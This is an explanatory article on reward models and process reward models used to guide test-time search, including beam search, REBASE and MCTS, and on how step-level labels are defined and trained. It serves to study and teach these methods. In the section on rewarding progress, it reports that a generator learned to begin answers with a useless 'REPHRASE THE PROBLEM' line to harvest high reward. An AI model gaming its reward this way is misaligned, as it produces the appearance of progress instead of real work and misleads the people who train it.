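# Reward-model ensembles and step-level rewards for test-time search with language models

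## Language models, search and learned scores

Test-time search is a family of methods for getting better answers from a trained language model. A program has the model write many solutions to one question, or many candidates for the next line of a single solution, and keeps the ones that score well. The scores usually come from a reward model, a second neural network trained to judge text. A reward model may give one score to a whole solution or score each line of the reasoning. All reward models make mistakes, so researchers also combine several into an ensemble and use the combined score to choose what to keep.

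Reward models are better known for their use in training, where a high reward makes the language model more likely to write similar text in future. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training rewards, which permanently change the model's weights, from search rewards, which guide the work on one question without changing the weights. Most research on such searches concerns mathematics, where a program can grade a solution by comparing its final answer with the known one.

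### How a language model writes a solution

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. From the question and the tokens so far, the network computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to 1. A program picks one token, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, accordingly write the probability of a whole text y, given a question x, as a product with one factor per token:

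p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Whether two runs give the same text depends on how the program picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so its text is the same each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At temperature 1, the program draws them at those rates. At temperature 0.5 the rates become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at temperature 2 about 0.67 and 0.33. Temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding. Each token affects the probabilities of all later tokens, so one early draw can lead two samples to use different methods and reach different answers.

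The generator is the model that proposes solutions. Researchers also call it the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A step is one unit of its written reasoning, usually a line or a paragraph. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues gave their generator a little extra training on solutions with one step per line, so that the boundaries between steps were easy to find. A prefix is the question plus the first few steps of a solution.

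The possible continuations form a tree. The question is the root, each node is a prefix, and the branches from a node are the different next steps the generator might write. (Wei and colleagues also describe trees in which each node is a complete solution and each branch rewrites it.) Even a tree with only ten steps and four options at each step contains 4¹⁰ complete solutions, a little over a million, which is too many to explore in full. A search procedure is a rule for allocating a few dozen or a few hundred samples within such a tree. From any node, a program can have the generator continue to the end of a solution. This continuation is called a rollout, and the share of rollouts that end correctly estimates how promising the prefix is.

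### Verifiers

A verifier is anything that scores solutions or prefixes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it as a function that takes a question and a response and returns a number. In that paper, reward models return any number from 0 to 1, while language models prompted to act as judges return either 0 or 1. A proof checker such as Lean is also a verifier. It is reliable, but it can only check proofs written in its own formal language.

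An outcome reward model (ORM) gives a complete solution a single score, normally the estimated probability that its final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step given the steps before it. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the ORM's score as p = ORM(q, x), for a question q and a solution x, and the PRM's score for step t as pₜ = PRM([q, x₁ … xₜ₋₁], xₜ). Depending on the PRM, a step's score may represent the correctness of the reasoning or the chance of finishing correctly from that point.

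Ranking complete solutions with a PRM also requires a rule for combining the step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, so a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.405. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) uses only the last step's score, which is 0.5 in this example.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) described the basic method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They used models from the GPT-3 family and GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school problems that take between two and eight steps of elementary arithmetic. They first trained a generator for two passes over the training problems, stopping there because further training made its solutions less varied. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a separate verifier on those labels. For each test problem,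 the generator wrote another 100 solutions, the verifier ranked them, and the program returned the top one. They acknowledge that the labels count a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

### Coverage and the gap a verifier can close

Sampling many solutions helps only if a correct one turns up and the program then picks it. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, call the first part coverage: the share of questions for which at least one of the sampled solutions is correct, whether or not anything selects it. It also goes by the name Pass@N, where N is the number of samples. To estimate it for a smaller number k, they draw N solutions to a question, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that k of the N, chosen at random, include a correct one:

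1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With ten solutions, three of them correct, and k = 2, the result is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. Coverage is the average of this result over all the questions. On word problems, a solution counts as correct if its final answer matches, even if it reached that answer by luck.

The share of questions on which the selected answer is correct cannot exceed coverage. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the difference between the two the generation-verification gap. Suppose the pool of samples contains a correct solution for 80 of 100 questions, and the program returns a correct one for 55. The gap is 25 percentage points, and a perfect verifier would close it. No selection rule can get the other 20 questions right, because the pool contains no correct solution for them.

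This accounting assumes a fixed pool of solutions. When a program scores partial solutions and drops some of them, the verifier also affects which solutions the generator completes, so a bad score can lower coverage.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Three common procedures let the generator finish every solution before anything gets a score. They differ only in how they treat the pool.

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, uses no verifier. The program samples N solutions and returns the most frequent final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) studied the method with 40 samples per question. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the method relies on the idea that many lines of reasoning lead to the same correct answer, while mistakes tend to produce different answers. As N grows, the vote converges on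 the generator's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. The method also requires answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out essays and most proofs.

Best-of-N samples N solutions, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. Because the choice depends only on the scores, a single overrated solution can spoil the result. Selecting too strongly on an imperfect score can make answers worse, which is called overoptimisation.

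Score-weighted voting combines these two methods. The program adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, then return the highest-scoring solution that reaches that answer. An ORM is enough for best-of-N and weighted voting. A PRM also works, but its step scores are then used only to judge finished solutions.

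### Choosing between unfinished ones

The remaining procedures act on scores for prefixes, and so they need a PRM or some substitute for one.

In greedy step selection, the program samples K candidates for the next step, keeps the one with the highest PRM score and continues from there. This differs from greedy decoding, which picks tokens by the generator's own probabilities. Uesato and colleagues used greedy step selection to produce training data, with 96 candidates per step and a limit of 15 steps. Every choice relies on the score of an unfinished solution. Because only one solution is completed, the program cannot make up for an early mistake by choosing among finished solutions.

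Beam search extends several prefixes in parallel. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* describes a version that samples N first steps and scores them with a PRM. It keeps the N/M highest-scoring prefixes and samples M next steps from each, which makes N prefixes again. It repeats the scoring and pruning until the solutions are complete or 40 rounds have passed, then picks the answer by a score-weighted vote over the finished solutions. A variant called lookahead search has the generator write up to k further steps from each prefix at temperature 0 and judges the prefix by the PRM score after those steps. Ordinary beam search is the case k = 0.

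Score-proportional branching replaces the sharp cut with a division of the budget. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, call their version REBASE, for reward balanced search. It starts with N first steps. At each depth the program subtracts the number of solutions that have just finished from the remaining budget B, then gives prefix j this many next steps:

Wⱼ = Round( B × exp(Rⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(Rₖ / T) )

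Rⱼ is the PRM score of prefix j, the sum runs over all prefixes at that depth, and T is a "balance temperature". A low T concentrates the budget on the highest-scoring prefixes, and a high T spreads it almost evenly. The scores therefore determine how many descendants each prefix has, possibly none. When the budget reaches zero, the program votes over the finished solutions or takes the best one.

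Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, comes from programs that play board games. Unlike the other procedures, it can return to a node that it passed over earlier. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, list its four phases. In selection, the program walks down from the root and at each node takes the child s with the largest value of

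Q(s) + c × √( ln N(parent) / N(s) )

where Q(s) is the average of the scores found so far at or below s, N counts visits, and c sets the weight on exploration. In expansion, the generator writes new next steps at the node where the walk ended. In simulation, rollouts from there yield a score. In backpropagation, the program adds that score to the averages of all nodes on the path and raises their visit counts. The square root favours neglected branches. Suppose a parent has ten visits, c is 1, and one child averages 0.6 over eight visits while another averages 0.5 over two. The formula gives about 1.14 for the first and 1.57 for the second, so the program tries the second.

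The source of the score varies. Wu and colleagues skip the rollouts and score each new node with a PRM, so the whole search depends on scores for partial solutions. With rollouts, the verifier scores only complete solutions, but the program still uses the result to judge the prefix the rollouts started from, and a handful of rollouts is a noisy sample. The final choice among the complete solutions in the tree is made the same way as in the other procedures.

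### One small tree, two answers

This example uses the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5?", whose correct answer is 60. The steps and scores below are invented. All the scores come from a single PRM, and the score for the last step is used as the score for the whole solution.

| First step | Score | Second step | Answer | Final score | Who samples it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
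| A: There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5. | 0.8 | Add the two counts. | 70 | 0.6 | both |
| A | 0.8 | Subtract one count from the other. | 30 | 0.2 | beam search |
| B: Start from the 50 even numbers. | 0.7 | Add the 20 multiples of 5. | 70 | 0.5 | both |
| B | 0.7 | Add the 10 odd multiples of 5. | 60 | 0.55 | beam search |
| C: Count the numbers divisible by neither, which end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. | 0.4 | There are 40, which leaves 60. | 60 | 0.9 | best-of-4 |
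| D: Such numbers are multiples of 10. | 0.2 | There are 10 of them. | 10 | 0.1 | best-of-4 |

Best-of-4 does not use the scores in the second column. It completes one solution from each of A, B, C and D, compares their scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, and returns 60. A majority vote over the same four solutions would instead return 70, which has two votes. A score-weighted vote would also return 70, with a total of 1.1 against 0.9 for 60.

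Beam search with N = 4 and M = 2 begins with the same four first steps but keeps only the top two, A and B, and samples two continuations of each. It also generates eight steps in total. Its finished solutions score 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.55, so it returns 70, whether it takes the highest score or a weighted vote. It drops C, which scored 0.4, before the generator can write the line that would have earned 0.9. The second continuation of B is correct but scores 0.05 less than the top solution, so the search fails to select a correct solution it has generated, which is an example of the generation-verification gap on a single question.

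The example does not show that this outcome is typical. If the PRM had given C's solution 0.5 and the second continuation of B 0.65, and both procedures chose the highest-scoring solution, best-of-4 would return 70 and beam search would return 60. REBASE would divide the four second steps according to its temperature. At T = 0.1 it would give three to A and one to B, and at T = 1 it would give one each to A, B, C and D.

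### Search from outside and reasoning inside

Developers also train current language models to use extra computation by writing a long chain of thought before they answer, in which the model can try an approach, find an error and start again. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) calls this internal scaling, and uses "external" for sampling and search with reward models. Internal scaling uses no separate score. The network that wrote the solution does any checking itself, and its abandoned attempts stay in the text, where they can influence what follows. In external scaling, a program outside the model holds the candidates and selects which of them to continue.

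*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) makes a slightly different distinction, between sequential work, where one model reasons and revises, and parallel work, where a verifier or selection rule chooses among several candidates. Beam search has elements of both, and *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) classes it as a hybrid. A model that reasons at length can also generate candidates for an external verifier to rank. For agents, which call tools as they work, a candidate may be the record of an entire run together with the files it changed.

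## What a score for a reasoning step can mean

Two process reward models can give the same step opposite scores and both be right, because researchers train them to estimate different things. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that papers use "process reward model" both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that predict eventual success. Researchers use "process reward" for at least four quantities: the correctness of a step, the value of a prefix, the viability of a prefix and the progress a step makes.

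### Four definitions

In the formulas below, p₀ is the question alone and pₜ is the question plus the first t steps.

Correctness depends only on what is already written. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. After one mistake the idea becomes blurred, since a later step can follow perfectly well from a false premise. The paper therefore labels whole prefixes. With 1 standing for correct, the label is

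C(pₜ) = 1 if none of the steps 1 to t is wrong, and 0 otherwise

Once C drops to 0 it stays there, so a model that predicts C is in effect a detector of first errors.

Value depends on which generator will finish the solution. For a generator G,

V_G(pₜ) = the probability that G, continuing from pₜ, reaches a correct final answer

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the process reward as the probability that a rollout from the prefix ends correctly. The usual estimate is the share of K rollouts from the prefix that do so, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls soft estimation.

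Viability is a yes-or-no matter:

U(pₜ) = 1 if at least one continuation of pₜ reaches a correct answer, and 0 otherwise

The matching "hard" estimate gives a prefix a 1 if any of the K rollouts succeeds. One success proves that the prefix is viable, but K failures don't prove that it isn't. If each rollout succeeds with probability 0.1, all of eight rollouts fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, and the prefix wrongly gets a 0. Taken literally, the definition also makes nearly every prefix viable, because ordinary sampling gives every token some probability, so a generator could in principle abandon any bad start and write a perfect solution after it. In practice, a hard label indicates whether success is common enough to appear in K rollouts, so it depends on the choice of K.

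Progress is the change in value that a step brings about:

A_G(pₜ) = V_G(pₜ) − V_G(pₜ₋₁)

A step's progress is the value after the step minus the value before it. Papers on reinforcement learning call this the advantage. Adding up the progress of every step in a finished solution cancels the intermediate values and leaves the value of the finished solution, which is 1 or 0, minus the value of the question before any steps.

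### Four test cases

The question from the previous section, how many numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5, shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose a generator gets the right answer, 60, in 60% of its attempts, so V(p₀) = 0.6. This value and the others here are invented.

- A correct but useless step: the generator restates the question. Its chances stay at 0.6.
- A wrong step that it usually repairs: it writes that there are 21 multiples of 5, but in most rollouts it goes on to list them and finds 20. The value slips to 0.55.
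- A sound first move that it seldom completes: it decides to count the numbers divisible by neither and subtract them from 100. This generator is weak and usually loses count, so the value falls to 0.1.
- Two errors that cancel: it writes that there are 49 even numbers, which lowers the value to 0.1, and then that there are 11 odd multiples of 5. The true counts are 50 and 10, but 49 + 11 is also 60. The second error raises the value to 0.95.

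The table treats a value of at least 0.5, or any positive progress, as approval.

| Latest step | Correct so far? | High value? | Viable? | Positive progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | yes | yes (0.6) | yes | no (0) |
| Slip that the generator usually repairs | no | yes (0.55) | yes | no (−0.05) |
| Sound move that it seldom completes | yes | no (0.1) | yes | no (−0.5) |
| Second of two cancelling errors | no | yes (0.95) | yes | yes (+0.85) |

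No two columns match. The only step with positive progress is a false statement that happens to undo an earlier one, and no step fails on viability.

Solutions that reach the correct answer despite a wrong step are common on hard problems. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a benchmark of solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. It includes 500 solutions with correct final answers to problems from OlympiadBench and 500 to problems from Omni-MATH, two sets of olympiad-level questions. The annotators found wrong steps in 32.2% of the OlympiadBench solutions and 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions.

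Correct but useless steps can also do more harm than a restatement. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 6, 6, 6 and 6, the step "6 − 6 = 0" is correct, but it leaves 0, 6 and 6, which cannot make 24. The step's correctness is 1, while its value and viability are both 0. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) labelled steps once for correctness alone and once for being both correct and useful for reaching the answer. The two sets of labels agreed 98.6% of the time on the school problems of GSM8K, but only 56.9% in the Game of 24.

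### Value models trained only on final answers

Estimating a value by rollouts takes a lot of compute, because each prefix needs its own batch of rollouts. Yu and colleagues showed that a network can learn to score prefixes from the final answers of complete solutions. Their outcome-supervised value model (OVM) is trained the same way as an outcome reward model, with 100 sampled solutions per question. The network learns to predict each solution's label, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, at every position in the solution, even many steps before the answer.

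The network cannot know at an early position which way a solution will go, so the best it can do is predict the average. Suppose ten of the sampled solutions begin with the same prefix, and seven of them end correctly. With squared error as the training loss, a score v for this prefix costs

7(v − 1)² + 3v²

which is smallest at v = 0.7. That is the share of continuations that succeeded, and so an estimate of the value. At the end of a finished solution the same network works as an ordinary outcome reward model, since there is nothing left to predict.

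The proof assumes that the network fits its training data perfectly, and it does not show how accurate the averages are. Few long prefixes occur twice among 100 samples, so most have only one training label, a 1 or a 0, and the network has to generalize from similar prefixes. The scores are also values for the generator that wrote the training solutions, and another generator may have a quite different chance of success from the same point.

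Yu and colleagues compared this model with two process reward models, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. One process reward model was trained on labels for whether steps were correct, and the other on labels for whether they were both correct and useful. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when each scorer picked the best of 20 finished solutions, and when it chose each step greedily from 20 candidates.

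| Scorer learned from | Game of 24, best-of-20 | Game of 24, step by step | GSM8K, best-of-20 | GSM8K, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 65.3 | 76.7 | 65.5 | 55.9 |
| Correctness of steps | 60.3 | 6.0 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| Correct and useful steps | 61.7 | 72.7 | 66.6 | 67.4 |

The correctness scorer was nearly as good as the others at choosing among finished solutions to the Game of 24, but it was useless at guiding the search because it scored only whether a step's arithmetic was right, not whether the step led to 24. On GSM8K, where correct steps nearly always help, the same kind of scorer did well at both tasks. The value model was the worst at guiding the search on GSM8K, by about eleven points, when the search kept a single prefix, but the gap nearly vanished when it kept two. Yu and colleagues suggest that GSM8K has too little training data for its difficulty, so a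 network learns more efficiently from labels for single steps.

### The case for rewarding progress

When a search compares steps that start from different prefixes, ranking them by value alone can favor a harmful step over a helpful one. Suppose a beam holds one prefix with a value of 0.7 and another with a value of 0.3. The generator writes a step that lowers the first value to 0.6 and a step that raises the second to 0.5. If the beam has one place left, the search keeps the first step even though it lowered the value.

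Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue from a case like this that beam search should also reward progress, which is −0.1 for one step and +0.2 for the other. A prefix can owe its high value entirely to earlier steps. A search that ranks by value alone therefore tends to fill its beam with the descendants of one early favourite, whatever the latest steps contributed. They propose the score

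V_G(pₜ) + α × A_M(pₜ)

where G is the generator, M is a second model called the prover, and α is a weight. They call a network that predicts the progress term a process advantage verifier, or PAV. Only the progress of the latest step enters the score. Adding up progress from the start of the solution would give the prover's value minus a constant, which would bring back a ranking by value.

If the generator served as its own prover, the two steps would score 0.6 − 0.1α and 0.5 + 0.2α, and the helpful step would score higher for any α above one third. Setlur and colleagues used held-out problems to choose an α of 0.5 for their two smaller generators and 0.2 for the largest.

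Setlur and colleagues nevertheless recommend a separate prover. A generator that almost never solves a problem has a value near 0 at every prefix, so its progress is also near 0 and doesn't show which step was better. A very strong prover is also uninformative, because it can recover from almost any mistake and its value stays near 1 whatever the generator writes. A useful prover lies between these extremes. Its chance of solving the problem should change noticeably with the generator's steps, but it should not rank those steps in the opposite order from the generator. Setlur and colleagues prove a version of this for reinforcement learning, where the guaranteed improvement grows with the variance of the prover's progress and shrinks when that progress conflicts too much with the generator's. A prover can meet these conditions even if it is weaker than the generator.

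The prover need not be another network, either. Their usual choice is the generator itself with K attempts and a perfect check on the answers, whose value follows from the generator's own:

V_M(pₜ) = 1 − (1 − V_G(pₜ))ᴷ

This is also the probability that a prefix passes the hard viability test with K rollouts. With K = 4, a rise from 0.05 to 0.10 becomes a rise from 0.19 to 0.34, while changes near 1 shrink. In the example, the fall from 0.7 to 0.6 becomes −0.02 and the rise from 0.3 to 0.5 becomes +0.18. At α = 0.5 the totals are 0.591 and 0.589, so the prefix with the higher value still ranks slightly higher. With these settings, progress changes the ranking mainly when the prefixes' values are already close.

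Rewarding the prover's value instead of its progress would work poorly. When Setlur and colleagues included a strong prover's value in a generator's reward, the generator learned to begin its answers with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The prover could solve the problem after that line, so the useless step always earned a high reward, even though its progress would have been about zero.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give a theoretical reason for the difference. They prove that a generator trained to maximise total progress, measured under any prover, has the same best strategy as one trained on final answers, because the cancellation described earlier reduces total progress to the final result minus a constant. Summed values do not cancel, so a solution can accumulate reward by including more steps where the value is high. They construct a case in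 which this loses at least a third of the maximum reward. Their theorems concern training, where rewards accumulate over a whole solution, so they do not establish that a beam search should rank single steps by progress.

Setlur and colleagues tested search with Google's Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. Beam search with the combined score was 8 to 10% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model. The abstract reports that it reduced computation by a factor of 1.5 to 5, but the results section reports a factor of 10 for the two smaller models and 5 for the largest, relative to best-of-128. They also report an eightfold saving over beam search on value alone, the comparison that isolates the effect of progress. With the 2-billion-parameter generator, a best-of-4 prover did better than best-of-2 or best-of-32.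 The largest generator gained more with the 9-billion-parameter model as prover than with itself in that role.

### Is the low-value branch still the worse bet?

A simple objection to all this is that a prefix with a value of 0.6 is more likely to succeed than one with a value of 0.5, however each got there. With one rollout from each, the chances of success are 0.6 and 0.5. With four, the chances of at least one success are 0.97 and 0.94. The generator continues from the current text, and a recent rise in value does not mean another will follow.

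Progress can therefore help only if the value leaves something out. It may leave out the effect of later guidance. V_G describes a generator that continues alone, but a search will keep choosing among its steps, and some prefixes may gain more from that than others. The value may also leave out the dependence between prefixes in a beam. Prefixes with a common ancestor share its mistakes, so one wrong early step can make them all fail. Setlur and colleagues found that beam search with the combined score produced at least one correct solution more often than beam search on value alone, which fits the second explanation. They also concede that ranking by value does not hurt on every problem, and that the harm disappears if the beam is large enough.

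Errors in the learned scores may account for part of the gain. In a further test, the combined score was better than the learned value at predicting whether the generator would finish correctly, especially at early steps. This could not happen with exact values, because an exact value is already the probability of finishing correctly. The progress term was probably compensating for errors in the value model, although it is itself the difference between two estimates and carries the errors of both.

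### Which score for which job

For pruning, the natural choice is a prefix's value for the generator that will complete it, perhaps with a progress term. A sound but difficult approach may then score low, which is appropriate because the search should use its samples elsewhere if the generator cannot finish that approach. Viability can be used to remove dead ends but not to rank the remaining prefixes. Correctness is a safe guide only on problems like those in GSM8K, where sound steps rarely lead to dead ends.

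Choosing among finished solutions requires the probability that each answer is right, which is the value at the last step. Progress isn't part of that probability, and Setlur and colleagues drop the progress term at this stage. How to combine step scores also depends on what they mean. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out that a product or a minimum makes sense when each score is the probability that one step is correct. Values overlap, because each one already estimates the probability that the same final answer is right. Multiplying values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.95 gives 0.34, which penalises the solution for earlier uncertainty that its last step resolved. In their tests, models trained on rollouts selected better with the last score alone, while models trained on the judgments of people or of another language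 model selected better with a product or minimum.

To locate an error, a model's scores must reflect whether each step is correct, and a model that selects solutions well may be bad at this. Zhang and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 860,000 samples with labels from rollouts and another on 264,000 with human labels. The rollout-trained model was slightly better at best-of-8 selection, with 65.9% against 64.9%, but it had over three times the data. The order reversed on *ProcessBench*, where a model must find the first wrong step or declare the solution sound, and its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. The model trained on human labels scored 56.5 and the rollout-trained model 40.1. The contrast was greatest for solutions with right answers and wrong steps. A model trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% of them, and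 one trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of rollout labels, found it in 3.8%.

A sudden drop in a value model's score can still indicate an error. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a scorer on final answers and marks the first step at which the score falls by more than a set proportion. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also classifies steps by the difference between successive scores. Such methods are likely to miss an error that the generator usually corrects, because the score changes little, and they may flag a correct step from which the generator cannot finish the solution. Labels on individual steps are therefore still worth collecting for error detection. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the model with the best overall result on *ProcessBench* was trained with additional large-scale step supervision.

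## How step-level reward models are trained

Developers train a process reward model on a large set of solutions with a label on every step. The labels may come from people, rollouts, other language models or proof checkers, and the meaning of the model's scores depends mostly on their source. Developers usually start with a language model that is already good at mathematics, add an output that gives a number between 0 and 1 at the end of each step, and adjust the weights until these numbers are close to the labels.

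### The loss

The usual measure of closeness is cross-entropy. For a solution of T steps, where yₜ is the label of step t and rₜ is the model's score, the loss is

L = −Σₜ [ yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ) ]

with the sum running over all T steps. If a step's label is 1, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most. The formula also works for labels between 0 and 1: a label of 0.25 costs least at a score of 0.25. As with squared error, the best single score for similar prefixes with different labels is the average label. Random errors in the labels therefore tend to cancel if there is enough data, but the model learns any consistent error along with everything else.

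### Steps marked by people

The best-known set of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues published in 2023. It contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions that a generator based on GPT-4 wrote for 12,000 MATH problems. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one method. They marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable, easy to verify and a move towards the solution. A step that met the first three conditions but made no progress was neutral, and any other step was negative. Lightman and colleagues got the best results by counting neutral steps as positive, which makes the score measure correctness more than progress.

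Because human labels are expensive, "Let's Verify Step by Step" used most of them on wrong solutions that its reward model scored highly. In each of ten rounds, the researchers sampled many solutions per problem, ranked them with the current model and gave labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. They retrained it between rounds. In a smaller simulation, where a large reward model replaced the human labellers, a similar selection rule was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. Selecting solutions this way also skews the data towards wrong answers. Only 13% of the solutions from these rounds end in a correct answer, although 74% of the labelled steps are correct.

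Even these labels contain errors. To join the project, a labeller had to agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers mixed more test questions into the later work and dropped labellers whose labelling quality fell too far.

In the ten rounds, labellers stopped at the first negative step. This saves effort and suits a model meant to detect the first error, but it provides no labelled examples of solutions that go wrong and then recover.

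### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with a program. For each prefix of a solution, a language model called the completer writes N continuations, and the program checks their final answers. The label is either hard (1 if any continuation reaches the correct answer, otherwise 0) or soft (the share that do). The training set has about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. A 7-billion-parameter completer wrote eight continuations per step, so a ten-step solution took 80 continuations to label.

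Eight rollouts give a rough estimate. The table shows how rough, for prefixes with different true chances of success.

| True chance of success | Chance that all eight fail (hard label 0) | Standard deviation of the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 6% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | almost 0 | 0.11 |

At a success rate of 10%, 29 rollouts would be needed to bring the chance of a false 0 below 5%. The risk also adds up over a solution. If a sound solution has five prefixes with a success rate of 0.3 each, at least one gets a false 0 about 26% of the time. Many training methods treat the first 0 as the first error and discard all later steps, so a false 0 can remove good steps from the data.

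Hard and soft labels train the network towards different scores, because it learns the average label. With eight rollouts, hard labels average 1 − (1 − V)⁸, where V is the prefix's value. This is 0.57 for a value of 0.1, 0.94 for 0.3 and practically 1 for 0.9, so the resulting scores can separate near-hopeless prefixes from the rest but barely distinguish a fair prefix from an excellent one. Individual soft labels are noisy, but their average is V.

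If hard labels are meant to mark correctness, extra rollouts mislabel fewer correct steps but more wrong ones. If the completer recovers from a wrong step in one attempt out of ten, the hard label will be 1 with probability 34% after four rollouts, 57% after eight and 95% after 29. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time at four rollouts, and agreement fell with more rollouts. Soft labels continued to get closer to the human labels, but verifiers trained on either kind performed about equally well.

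### Searching for the first error

A program can save rollouts by looking only for the first error. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* introduces OmegaPRM, which finds this error by binary search. Suppose an eight-step solution has a wrong answer and its first error is in step 7. The program runs a batch of rollouts from the first four steps. At least one succeeds, so the program moves on to step 6, where at least one succeeds again, and then to step 7, where all fail. This locates the error in three batches, while checking each step in order would take seven.

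OmegaPRM also keeps the rollouts. Each one is a new solution that branches off from an earlier one, so the rollouts form a tree, and the program can start another binary search from any of them. It uses a version of Monte Carlo tree search to choose where to search next.

Binary search is valid in principle because if a longer prefix can be continued to the right answer, so can every shorter one, through the same steps. But each test only samples some of the possible continuations. If step 4 is sound but the completer seldom succeeds from it, all eight rollouts may fail, and the program then looks for an error in steps 1 to 4, which contain none. In a step-by-step check, a false 0 spoils the label of that step, but in a binary search it sends all the remaining tests to the wrong half.

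*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses an adaptive search that runs more rollouts where the result is uncertain, starting with 6 and allowing up to 32.

### Labels depend on who wrote the rollouts

A rollout label measures how well one particular model, the completer, finishes the solution. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave labels closer to human judgments. When they trained a completer on data that excluded the questions it would later complete, its labels were markedly worse. A step's label can therefore depend on whether the completer was trained on the question.

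This matters when another generator does the searching. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a score r into two parts. If G wrote the rollouts for training and H is the generator used in the search,

r − V_H = (r − V_G) + (V_G − V_H)

Suppose generator G succeeds from a prefix 70% of the time, generator H succeeds 40% of the time, and the reward model scores the prefix 0.75. As an estimate of H's success rate, that score is too high by 0.35. Of this error, 0.05 is the reward model's error in estimating G's success rate, and 0.30 is the difference between G's and H's success rates. More training data from G can reduce the first part but not the second.

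Qiao and colleagues measured this on problems that combine text and images. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on public rollout labels, then estimated the success rate of a weaker, 2-billion-parameter generator from 16 rollouts per prefix. The reward model's scores were higher on average than the estimated success rates, and the gap was larger on an unfamiliar set of problems.

An overestimate does harm only if its size differs between prefixes, since a search just compares scores. For example, G may be able to finish a short, clever argument that H usually gets wrong, while both can finish a tedious calculation. The reward model then steers H towards the clever argument.

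The best completer therefore depends on what the labels are for. If they should approximate correctness, a strong completer is better because it fails less often after a sound step. If they should guide a search, the best completer is the generator that will be used in that search.

### Judges and proof checkers

A language model can also label steps directly, by reading the solution and deciding whether each step is right. This needs no rollouts, so the labels don't depend on whether some generator can finish the problem. Their accuracy depends on the judge's ability and the clarity of the question it is asked. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter judge for tasks in which a model searches for documents before answering. In a sample of 50 solutions, the judge agreed with the researchers' own labels 84% of the time. Its agreement with a more capable language model varied widely by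 kind of step. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for search queries and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the judge had to decide whether a passage added useful new information.

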